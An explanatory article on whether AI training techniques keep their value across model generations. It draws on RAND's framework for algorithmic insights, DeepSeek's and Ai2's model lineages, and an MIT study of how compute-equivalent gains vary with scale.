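# Do AI training secrets keep their value from one model generation to the next?

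## What is an algorithmic insight, and what would it mean for one to last?

Companies that develop large AI models hold two kinds of valuable secret. One is the trained model, a file of numbers called weights. The other is the know-how used to build it, such as how to arrange the network, how to clean the data, which settings keep a long training run stable, and how to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that can write software. Weights belong to a single model, but the company can in principle reuse know-how when it trains the next one. How long the know-how stays useful affects how much effort should go into protecting it.

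Developers already treat this know-how as something competitors would want. In late 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

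### Weights, training stages and recipes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains in its introduction for policymakers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computer chips can run the model.

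Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet behave as developers want. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour and skills by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

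Pretraining and post-training need different measures. Pretraining is usually measured by loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, although models learn to solve science problems and write code during that later stage. A company could therefore make a large advance in post-training without any change in its pretraining loss.

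A recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: architecture, optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), settings, data preparation and post-training. A model generation is a new flagship model from the same developer, usually with a new pretraining run. Developers can also keep a model current by fine-tuning it further, without repeating pretraining. If two successive models share a base model, their shared architecture is weak evidence that the architecture has lasted, because the developer didn't have to choose it again.

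### What counts as an insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both an idea and its working implementation, but not weights, raw datasets or computing power. For example, a new method for cleaning web text at scale counts as an insight, but the cleaned text does not. The definition also excludes public knowledge, such as the general concept of backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight), unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

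RAND sorts insights into three classes:

- Training-time insights change what developers train or how they train it. The Transformer belongs here, the network design behind most current language models, along with optimisers, techniques that keep training stable, data curation methods, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing budget.
- Post-training insights improve a base model after pretraining, typically at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, is the best-known case.
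- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. One is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Another is scaffolding, software around a model that lets it plan and use tools.

The categories overlap. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, appears in RAND's lists both as a training-time strategy and as a way of cutting deployment costs. A more serious problem is that RAND's detailed examples all come from published papers, since nobody can cite a technique that is still secret. Research on how long insights last has the same limitation. It mostly follows published techniques, and the ones that companies hold back may stay useful for a longer or shorter time.

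Most of the properties that RAND attaches to an insight concern how easily it leaks. These include its size, how many employees need it, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. Two others affect its value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily the insight moves across model families, hardware, tasks and types of data. Shelf life is how long it stays "differentially valuable", meaning valuable to its holder in a way that it is not to everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues break shelf life down into whether the technique will still be worth using given the pace of progress elsewhere, and how long another party will take to discover it independently. By their account, some innovations confer an advantage for weeks, while others might do so for years.

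### The claim of a "generative advantage"

Based on these properties, RAND contrasts stealing a model with stealing the knowledge of how to build one. Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run or fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen insight doesn't come with a model to run, but it gives the thief what RAND calls a "generative advantage", meaning the thief can apply it across several model generations and adapt it to different infrastructure. RAND concludes that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

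A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine, for example, an adversary that obtained the core techniques of RLHF before they were published. That adversary would have had no model to deploy, but it could have greatly improved every large language model it trained afterward.

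The argument is plausible, but RAND did not measure how long insights stay useful. The study's data came mainly from a workshop and interviews in which experts judged how feasible various attacks were and how well various defences would work. RAND lists one of the study's twenty participants under AI research, and most of the others were security specialists. RAND also declines to estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do. So the generative advantage is best treated as a hypothesis about how techniques behave over time, which can be tested against the record of AI development.

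### Measuring what a technique is worth

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of a technique's value. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a technique cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in a training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) used this measure to put post-training techniques that are otherwise hard to compare on one scale. It estimated, without new experiments, that most of the techniques it surveyed raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

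*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method so that it can vary with the compute budget. If an old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same performance with only C/f(C), the gain at that budget is f(C).

Suppose f is 2. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOPs with the new method then gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2×10²⁵. Researchers often call the larger figure "effective compute", as an essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI explains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites his remark as context for its own experiments.

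Whether f stays constant depends on how each method responds to more compute. In many experiments, loss falls towards a floor that no model can get below, and the remaining distance to the floor shrinks as a power of compute. Write that distance as a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

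If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning the technique saves the same proportion of compute on runs of every size. If β is larger than α, the new method makes better use of extra compute, so its gain grows with the budget; if β is smaller, the gain shrinks as the budget grows. On a graph of capability against log compute, a constant gain shifts the whole curve sideways, while a gain that varies with compute changes the curve's slope.

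The table shows three imaginary techniques that all start with a gain of 2. The second technique's gain grows in proportion to C^0.25, and the third's shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15).

| Old method's budget (FLOPs) | Constant gain | Growing gain | Shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁵ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2×10²⁶ | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 2×10²⁷ | 2.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

A developer who tested the techniques only at the smallest of these budgets could not tell them apart. At a budget two steps larger, one technique saves more than five-sixths of the compute and another saves nothing. A single figure for effective compute hides this dependence on scale. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this problem in its own use of effective compute, giving the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny model and ten on an enormous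 one. Small-scale experiments suggest that a few historically important gains did grow with scale.

C is the compute the old method spends, and it is easy to evaluate f at the new method's budget by mistake. With the growing technique in the table, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs with the new method matches an old-method run of about 4.3×10²⁶, so the gain is about 4.3. Evaluating f at 10²⁶ would give only 3. If the gain is constant, both values are the same.

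The measure also misses much of what RAND's definition covers. Gundlach and colleagues note that some techniques save few FLOPs but make training more reliable. They add that others, such as FlashAttention (a faster way of running one part of the Transformer), save time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Quantising a finished model makes it cheaper to serve but doesn't change the cost of training it. Continued use in later models may be better evidence of such insights' value than any multiplier.

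### Four ways to lose value

An insight can lose its value when a better technique replaces it. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger network and more data. In 2022, a second team published a rule that gave data a larger share. This rule, now known as Chinchilla scaling, became the standard advice. A company that had kept the 2020 rule secret would then have been protecting the worse of the two rules.

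The technique's gain may instead shrink as models grow, even if no better technique replaces it, as in the last column of the table. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company can therefore lose the value of an insight by training a larger model, without any action by a competitor.

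Sometimes the problem that a technique solved disappears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026 by a writer who claims no experience of training language models, describes a class of "optimizations" specific to one combination of hardware and model size. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share of the chips' capacity that it uses falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then find clever ways to bring the figure back to 60%. Their work is valuable while the cluster is in use, but some of it may be irrelevant to the next cluster, which will have its own bottlenecks. The engineers' skill at finding such fixes may well still be useful there.

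Finally, rivals may obtain the insight by stealing it, hiring people who know it, reading a publication, studying a product, or discovering it themselves. Unlike the other three losses, this one leaves the technique working as well as before. The Transformer has been public since 2017 and still underlies most leading models, but for years it has given no company an edge over others that also have it.

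RAND's concept of shelf life combines replacement and independent discovery, which suits a security officer deciding what to guard but is less useful for studying what happens to techniques over time. Evidence that developers still use a method does not show whether its gain has held up on larger models, and neither fact shows whether competitors have it too.

### Persistence and compounding

A technique persists if later model generations still use it and benefit from it. Compounding is a stronger property, and it has two senses. In the first, the gains from successive techniques multiply, so a developer who adopts one technique that doubles efficiency and another that triples it gets a sixfold gain. In the second, earlier insights make later ones easier to find. Techniques can persist without compounding in either sense. For example, two methods that double and triple efficiency on their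 own might remain in every model a company trains but give only a fourfold gain together, because they partly fix the same weakness.

RAND's RLHF example blurs the difference between persistence and compounding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an adversary with early knowledge of the method would have had an advantage that "compounded across every subsequent model generation". But they describe a method that helps each new model in turn, which is persistence. If RLHF makes every model better by the same amount, a developer using it is no further ahead of a rival without it in the fifth generation than in the first. For the lead to widen, RLHF would have to work better on larger models, multiply the gains from the developer's later discoveries, or speed up those discoveries.

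## Which architectural and optimiser techniques stay in use in successor models?

One way to find out whether techniques persist is to compare successive models from a single developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about how they build their leading models for outsiders to do this. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models' weights with detailed technical reports. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, releases weights and reports too, along with its training data and code.

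### The DeepSeek lineage

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. According to its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026), V3 followed on 26 December 2024, V3.2 on 1 December 2025, a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026. The company described these later models in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

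Some releases updated an earlier model instead of starting a new generation. DeepSeek pretrained V3 from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), V4 on 32 to 33 trillion and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. It could therefore choose every part of V4 and V4.1-Flash afresh. For V3.2, DeepSeek took the base model of V3.1, an update of V3, and trained it on about 0.95 trillion more tokens, so the features V3.2 shares with V3 are weak evidence that techniques last across generations.

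| Technique | First used in | V3.2 | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | V2 | Kept | Kept, with minor changes to routing | Kept |
| Multi-head latent attention | V2 | Kept | Replaced, though parts survive | Parts survive |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | V3 | Kept | Kept | Kept, and extended to images |
| Multi-token prediction | V3 | Kept | Kept unchanged | Replaced by a separately trained drafting module |
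| Sparse attention | V3.2 | New | Modified to work on compressed entries | Modified so that layers share entries |
| Heavily compressed attention | V4 | – | New | Dropped |
| Ordinary residual connections | Before V2 | Kept | Replaced by a multi-stream version | Multi-stream version modified |
| AdamW optimiser | Before V2 | Kept | Replaced by Muon for most weights | Confined to a few small parameters |

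### Expert layers and load balancing

Each layer of a Transformer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many separate networks called experts. A router scores each token against every expert and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek's version, DeepSeekMoE, uses more and narrower experts than earlier designs, and some of its experts process every token.

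A model with this design has a very large number of parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, or about 5.5%. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%.

DeepSeek's engineers changed only details of the DeepSeekMoE design for V4. They changed the function that computes the router's scores and removed a limit on how many machines a token's experts could be spread across. They also gave the lowest layers a fixed rule that assigns each token to experts based on its identity. This rule seems to have been short-lived, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes every feed-forward layer as standard DeepSeekMoE.

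Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained and the chips that hold them underused. Developers usually countered this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven routing added to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of each underloaded one.

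DeepSeek used the same method in V4 and V4.1-Flash, with a step size of 0.001 in both. V4.1-Flash also reads images, and image tokens may favour different experts from text tokens, so DeepSeek gave each expert separate biases for text and images. All three models also have a very small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text, so the name "auxiliary-loss-free" is slightly too strong.

### Attention changes with almost every model

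Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then mixes the earlier tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. Many "heads" do this in parallel. The model stores old keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the length of the text and can become the main limit on serving long documents.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the key-value cache. For each token, the model stores one short vector that every attention head can use to rebuild its own keys and values. Earlier methods saved memory by giving the model fewer sets of keys and values, but they performed worse than full attention. MLA needed far less cache and performed better, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

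V3.2 kept MLA and added DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small "lightning indexer" scores all earlier tokens for relevance, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For a text of length L, the main attention's work therefore grows with 2,048 × L instead of L². The indexer still scans everything, but each of its comparisons takes much less compute. DeepSeek tested this change more cleanly than most in this lineage. It gave an experimental version of V3.2 the same post-training as its predecessor and matched the data for the added pretraining to data the predecessor had already used. The two models performed about equally well, and the new one was much cheaper to run on long texts.

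V4 alternates between two new attention methods. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one and applies V3.2's indexer to the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries. Both methods keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs and 27% of the computation per token.

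Less than five months later, DeepSeek dropped the heavily compressed method and simplified the sparse one. In V4.1-Flash, groups of layers share a single set of cache entries and often the same selection from it. The part of the cache that covers the whole text is about a quarter the size it was in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. DeepSeek announced V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new architecture family, retired V4-Flash and began phasing out V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026).

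### How much of latent attention survives in V4

Accounts of V4 differ on whether it still uses MLA. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which includes experiments on V4-Flash, calls the model's attention DeepSeek Sparse Attention and reports running it on the serving software's "sparse MLA" backend. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, lists the experts and multi-token prediction among the designs inherited from V3, but not MLA.

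The equations show how both descriptions arose. Leave aside the part of the calculation that tracks word order. In V3, the model first compresses the current token into a short vector q, and head i turns this into a query U_i·q. For an earlier token j, the model has cached a short vector c_j, which the head turns into a key K_i·c_j. The match between them is

(U_i·q)ᵀ(K_i·c_j) = (K_iᵀU_i·q)ᵀc_j.

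On the right-hand side, the matrix K_i is grouped with the query. Each head can now compare its query directly with c_j without rebuilding its own keys. V3.2 already ran MLA in this form, with all heads reading the same cached vector.

V4 replaces V3's product K_iᵀU_i with a single learned matrix W_i, and compares W_i·q with a cached entry that stands for several tokens and serves as both key and value. It no longer uses MLA as a named design, and it drops the matrices that rebuilt separate keys and values for each head and the extra key that carried word order in V3. But it keeps MLA's main idea by retaining the compressed query and the one small vector that all heads share, which is where MLA's saving came from.

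V4 kept more of V3.2's sparse attention. It scores merged entries with the same formula that V3.2 used for single tokens. V4-Flash selects 512 entries that each represent four tokens, for a total of 2,048 tokens, the same number that V3.2 selected.

### Multi-token prediction and residual connections

Language models normally learn by predicting the next token. DeepSeek added a small module to V3 that also predicts the token after that, and found that the extra training signal improved benchmark results. The module can also speed up text generation by drafting a token ahead, which the main model can check more quickly than it could produce it.

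V4 has exactly the same arrangement as V3, and DeepSeek's engineers said they kept it because V3 had validated it. They then left the module out of V4.1-Flash's pretraining. They replaced it with a new drafter called DSpark, which proposes five tokens at once, and trained it after pretraining while holding the main network fixed. V4.1-Flash therefore still uses drafting, but its pretraining no longer includes the module's extra training signal.

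Residual connections had a longer run. In a standard Transformer, each block adds its output F(x) to its input x, so that information can pass through many layers intact. Outside researchers had proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single stream x with several parallel streams X and learned mixing matrices:

X_new = B·X + C·F(A·X).

DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For V4 it restricted B to matrices with no negative entries in which each row and column sums to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. V4 has four streams. With one stream, B must equal 1, and if A and C are also 1 the formula becomes x + F(x), so the new connection generalises the old one. In V4.1-Flash, each block reuses the matrix A that the previous block computed, which halves memory traffic in deployment with a negligible loss of quality.

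### Muon's spread between laboratories

For years the standard optimiser for language models was AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's step from that weight's own recent gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change would reduce the model's errors. Keller Jordan and colleagues published another optimiser, Muon, in 2024 after developing it in a contest to train small models quickly. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M points in each independent direction. Muon discards Σ and steps along UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the step.

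Moonshot, another Chinese company, adapted Muon to larger models in 2025. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two obstacles. First, some weights grew too large for the 16-bit number format used in training. Second, Muon works only on matrices, so Adam still had to update the remaining parameters, and each optimiser needed its own learning rate (the setting that controls step size).

Moonshot dealt with the growing weights by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It also rescaled the updates so that one learning rate suits both optimisers. In an m × n matrix, the entries of UVᵀ have a typical size of 1/√max(m, n), so multiplying them by 0.2·√max(m, n) brings them to about 0.2, close to what Adam produces. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot showed that this worked by training Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active,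 on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Another problem appeared at the scale of Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model of July 2025. Attention logits, the raw scores that compare queries with keys, could grow out of control during training. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, scales down the query and key weights of any head whose logits pass a set limit.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4's weights, along with Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling. Moonlight and Kimi K2 both used a rescaling factor of 0.2, and V4 uses 0.18, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). DeepSeek did not adopt QK-Clip, which still works as well as before, because V4's new attention design made it unnecessary. The design allowed engineers to normalise queries and cached entries directly, rescaling each vector to a standard size before any comparison, which stops the logits from growing too large.

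Muon has kept developing since then. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek applies it separately to each attention head's query and key weights, and reports that this works better than treating all heads together. It adds that work on two other models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu), confirms the advantage. DeepSeek also now trains the large tables that convert between tokens and vectors with a new method resembling Muon instead of AdamW.

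DeepSeek kept using some of its know-how about AdamW after AdamW stopped being its main optimiser. It chose the factor 0.18 so that it could reuse the learning rates it had already worked out for AdamW.

### A second lineage: OLMo

Ai2's OLMo models are much smaller than DeepSeek's, and Ai2 gives a reason for most changes. The original model, described in *OLMo* (2024), was a Transformer without bias terms, the constants that many networks add after each matrix multiplication. Ai2 followed Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA in leaving them out, which made training more stable. Ai2 also padded one large matrix to 50,304 rows, a multiple of 128, because chips process such sizes faster.

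In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 describes OLMo 2's architecture as very similar to that of the first OLMo. Its researchers made two notable changes after experiments showed that these changes improved stability. They moved normalisation from the input of each attention and feed-forward block to its output, so an attention block computes x + Norm(Attention(x)). They also normalised queries and keys before comparing them.

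Olmo 3 kept both changes, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) explains that the second stops attention logits from growing too large. However, Olmo 3 changed how far back most layers attend. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that Ai2 doubled the length of text used in pretraining from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens and, to limit the extra computation, restricted three of every four layers to the previous 4,096 tokens. The final layer always attends to the full text.

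Ai2 and DeepSeek both normalise queries and keys to control logits, and both limit some of the attention in their models to a sliding window of recent tokens.

### Which parts last

The basic Transformer has lasted longest in both the DeepSeek and Ai2 lineages. Among later additions, the expert layers, which DeepSeek has used in every flagship model since V2, and the balancing method that supports them have lasted longest. Ai2 kept its stability measures in the one succession so far in which it could have dropped them.

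Attention techniques were replaced fastest, probably because developers kept needing them to handle longer inputs. V3 handled texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and V4 handles a million. AI agents accumulate text as they work through long tasks, which made it even more important to process long inputs efficiently. A technique designed to relieve a bottleneck becomes a candidate for replacement whenever the bottleneck moves. The demands on the routing of tokens to experts did not change comparably, except when models began to take images, which DeepSeek handled with a second set of biases.

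Most replacements in these lineages keep much of what they replaced. DeepSeek's engineers describe three ways to shrink the cache, and their savings multiply. MLA made the entries smaller, V4's merging reduced the number of entries per text, and V4.1-Flash reduced the number of layers that store their own entries. A company that had learned only V2's attention design in 2024 would have had DeepSeek's current method for almost two years. After that, the method would have been outdated, but the company would still have had much of the groundwork for the new one.

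DeepSeek kept its underlying approaches longer than the details of how it implemented them. It changed the router's scoring function, the number of entries that attention selects and the way attention merges them. A stolen codebase from the V3 period would need substantial rewriting to train a model like V4.1-Flash, though the thief's engineers would recognise most of the concepts.

### Why continued use is imperfect evidence of value

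Developers sometimes keep a technique because removing it would be expensive. DeepSeek says it built V3.2's sparse attention on top of MLA so that it could continue training from the existing model. Abandoning MLA would probably have required a new pretraining run.

Caution also leads developers to keep old techniques, even when they start afresh. V4's attention design was a large gamble, and its engineers write that "to minimize risk, we retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks". They acknowledge that this made the architecture relatively complex and promise to reduce it to its essentials. They carried over multi-token prediction unchanged, then removed it from pretraining in the next architecture. Someone judging from V4 alone would have expected it to last longer.

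Existing software also helps keep older techniques in use. Fast training depends on kernels, small programs that engineers tune by hand for one operation on one type of chip. A new technique has to compete with an old one that already has good kernels. In V3.2, the kernels were efficient only if many queries shared each cache entry, so DeepSeek used the form of MLA that allows this. The optimiser can also constrain later designs. For V4.1-Flash, engineers replaced the opening layer of a standard image-processing network with a different type so that the Muon optimiser could train it.

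A developer may drop a technique that works. DeepSeek left one small component of the original design out of Engram, the memory module in V4.1-Flash. The component improved performance, but not enough to justify the complexity it added to the software that serves the model.

Published lineages are also subject to survivorship bias. Technical reports mostly describe what went into the finished model, and outsiders then follow the techniques prominent enough to have names. Hundreds of smaller adjustments may have been used and then dropped without a mention. The proportion of entries marked "kept" in the table is therefore likely to be higher than the proportion DeepSeek kept of everything it tried.

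Better results in a new model don't show which of its inherited parts still help. The base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with less than half as many parameters. But DeepSeek changed the attention, residual connections, optimiser and data together, and used more than twice as many training tokens as for V3. To isolate the effect of one part, developers would have to train the same model without it, which they can rarely afford at full size.

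Adoption by another company is better evidence of a technique's value than retention by the same one, because the adopter has to change a setup that already works. DeepSeek had well-tested settings for AdamW and had to rework part of its training software to use Muon efficiently. It probably would not have done that work unless it expected Muon to help. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu read one another's reports, so their shared use of Muon is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

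## Does a technique's gain survive when the next model is larger?

To learn whether a technique saves as large a share of compute on a larger model, researchers have to compare models with and without it at several sizes. These tests are so expensive at full size that most of the evidence comes from small models. DeepSeek's long use of expert layers doesn't show whether they save as large a share of compute on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters as on a smaller one.

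Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran the broadest set of such experiments. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### Small gains that hold steady

The MIT group started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer and changed one component at a time. For each version, they retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

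| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each block instead of its output | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking word order with rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05 |

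None of these changes halves the compute needed. The group then trained three families of models, with up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains vary with size. The "Modern Transformer" has current components. The "Retro Transformer" uses older choices for normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. The third family is LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which developers used for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward.

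In all three families, loss fell towards a floor of about 1.9, and the gap above that floor shrank as a power of compute. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every size in the experiments. If the small difference is real, the gain would grow by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as negligible and expect imperfect tuning to cause larger errors than the curve fitting does. They also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and plain gradient descent.

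The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, at 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the Modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor), and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 (2.5 above the floor). Given the two exponents, the formula for scale-dependent gains implies that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute budget, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in that budget.

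### From small models to a 3,360-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets that developers of notable models were using. At 2017 levels, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes to about 77×. At the 2023 level of about 1.3×10²² FLOPs, the total gain from all the techniques they considered comes to 3,360×. It has three factors:

- 352× comes from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer.
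- 3.7× comes from correcting the rule for dividing compute between network size and data.
- 2.6× comes from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers that the group took from other papers.

Because the factors multiply, the group compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the corrected rule for 16%. The value of both changes depends on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs would have gained a factor of about 20 from the decade's progress.

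Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a much higher total of more than 20,000× in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, as does Epoch AI. Both relied on an earlier version of the paper and on projections to about 2025, when budgets were larger.

### A rule that worked only at small scale

The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, replaced the one Kaplan and co-authors published in 2020. Training a Transformer takes about C = 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Under the 2020 rule, N grows as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. In the fit from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, N grows as about C^0.45 and D as about C^0.55.

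Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules, and for the compute that the 2022 rule needs to match a model built by the 2020 rule. They produce these results:

| Budget (FLOPs) | 2020 rule | 2022 rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 |
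| 10²³ | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the two rules lead to almost the same model. At 10²³ FLOPs, the later rule leads to a model a fifteenth the size of the older rule's, trained on fifteen times as much text. Training by the later rule could match the older rule's result with about a seventh of the compute.

Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. Kaplan and co-authors had also left some parameters out of their count and used the same length of warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises, for runs of every size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge.

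A company that had tested the 2020 rule thoroughly at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would have had no warning of this. The same is true of any private scaling rule today, because developers set these rules with small runs and use them for large ones. The 3.7× in the historical total is less certain than the error, because it assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule and then switched. For many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

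### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest networks in the MIT experiments are tiny by current standards, and the 2023 budget is at least ten thousand times what the group used for any of them. Epoch AI described the earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". It pointed out that the way a technique's gain depends on scale might itself change at larger scales.

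Small errors in the exponents also cause large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction. With the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Changing the exponent alone, which also alters the predicted losses within the experiments, gave a range from 17× to more than 2 million×. In every case, the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule accounted for most of the gain. The study therefore gives better evidence about which of its techniques mattered most than about how much they saved.

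The results may also depend on tuning. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was inherently bad at training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might bring them closer to Transformers too. The models also process only 128 tokens at a time, which may hide part of some components' effect. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding, for instance, to depend on the length of the text.

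The group ran no experiments on data. They left better datasets out of the 3,360× figure because the published estimates were too uncertain. They also did not study techniques introduced after 2023 or any form of reinforcement learning.

They also assumed that mixture-of-experts layers give the same twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two papers that suggest the gain keeps rising with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOPs and the other a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOPs. These estimates are far apart, so the size of the effect is unclear. But if the gain does rise with compute, mixture-of-experts, the addition DeepSeek has kept longest, has become more valuable with each larger model.

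A gain that grows with compute is worth most to developers with the largest budgets, so a thief with a small cluster would benefit less from stealing it. Forethought argues that such a technique also becomes easier to find as budgets rise. Even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM, so if nobody had published the design in 2017, someone would almost certainly have noticed it by 2026.

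### Progress compared with what?

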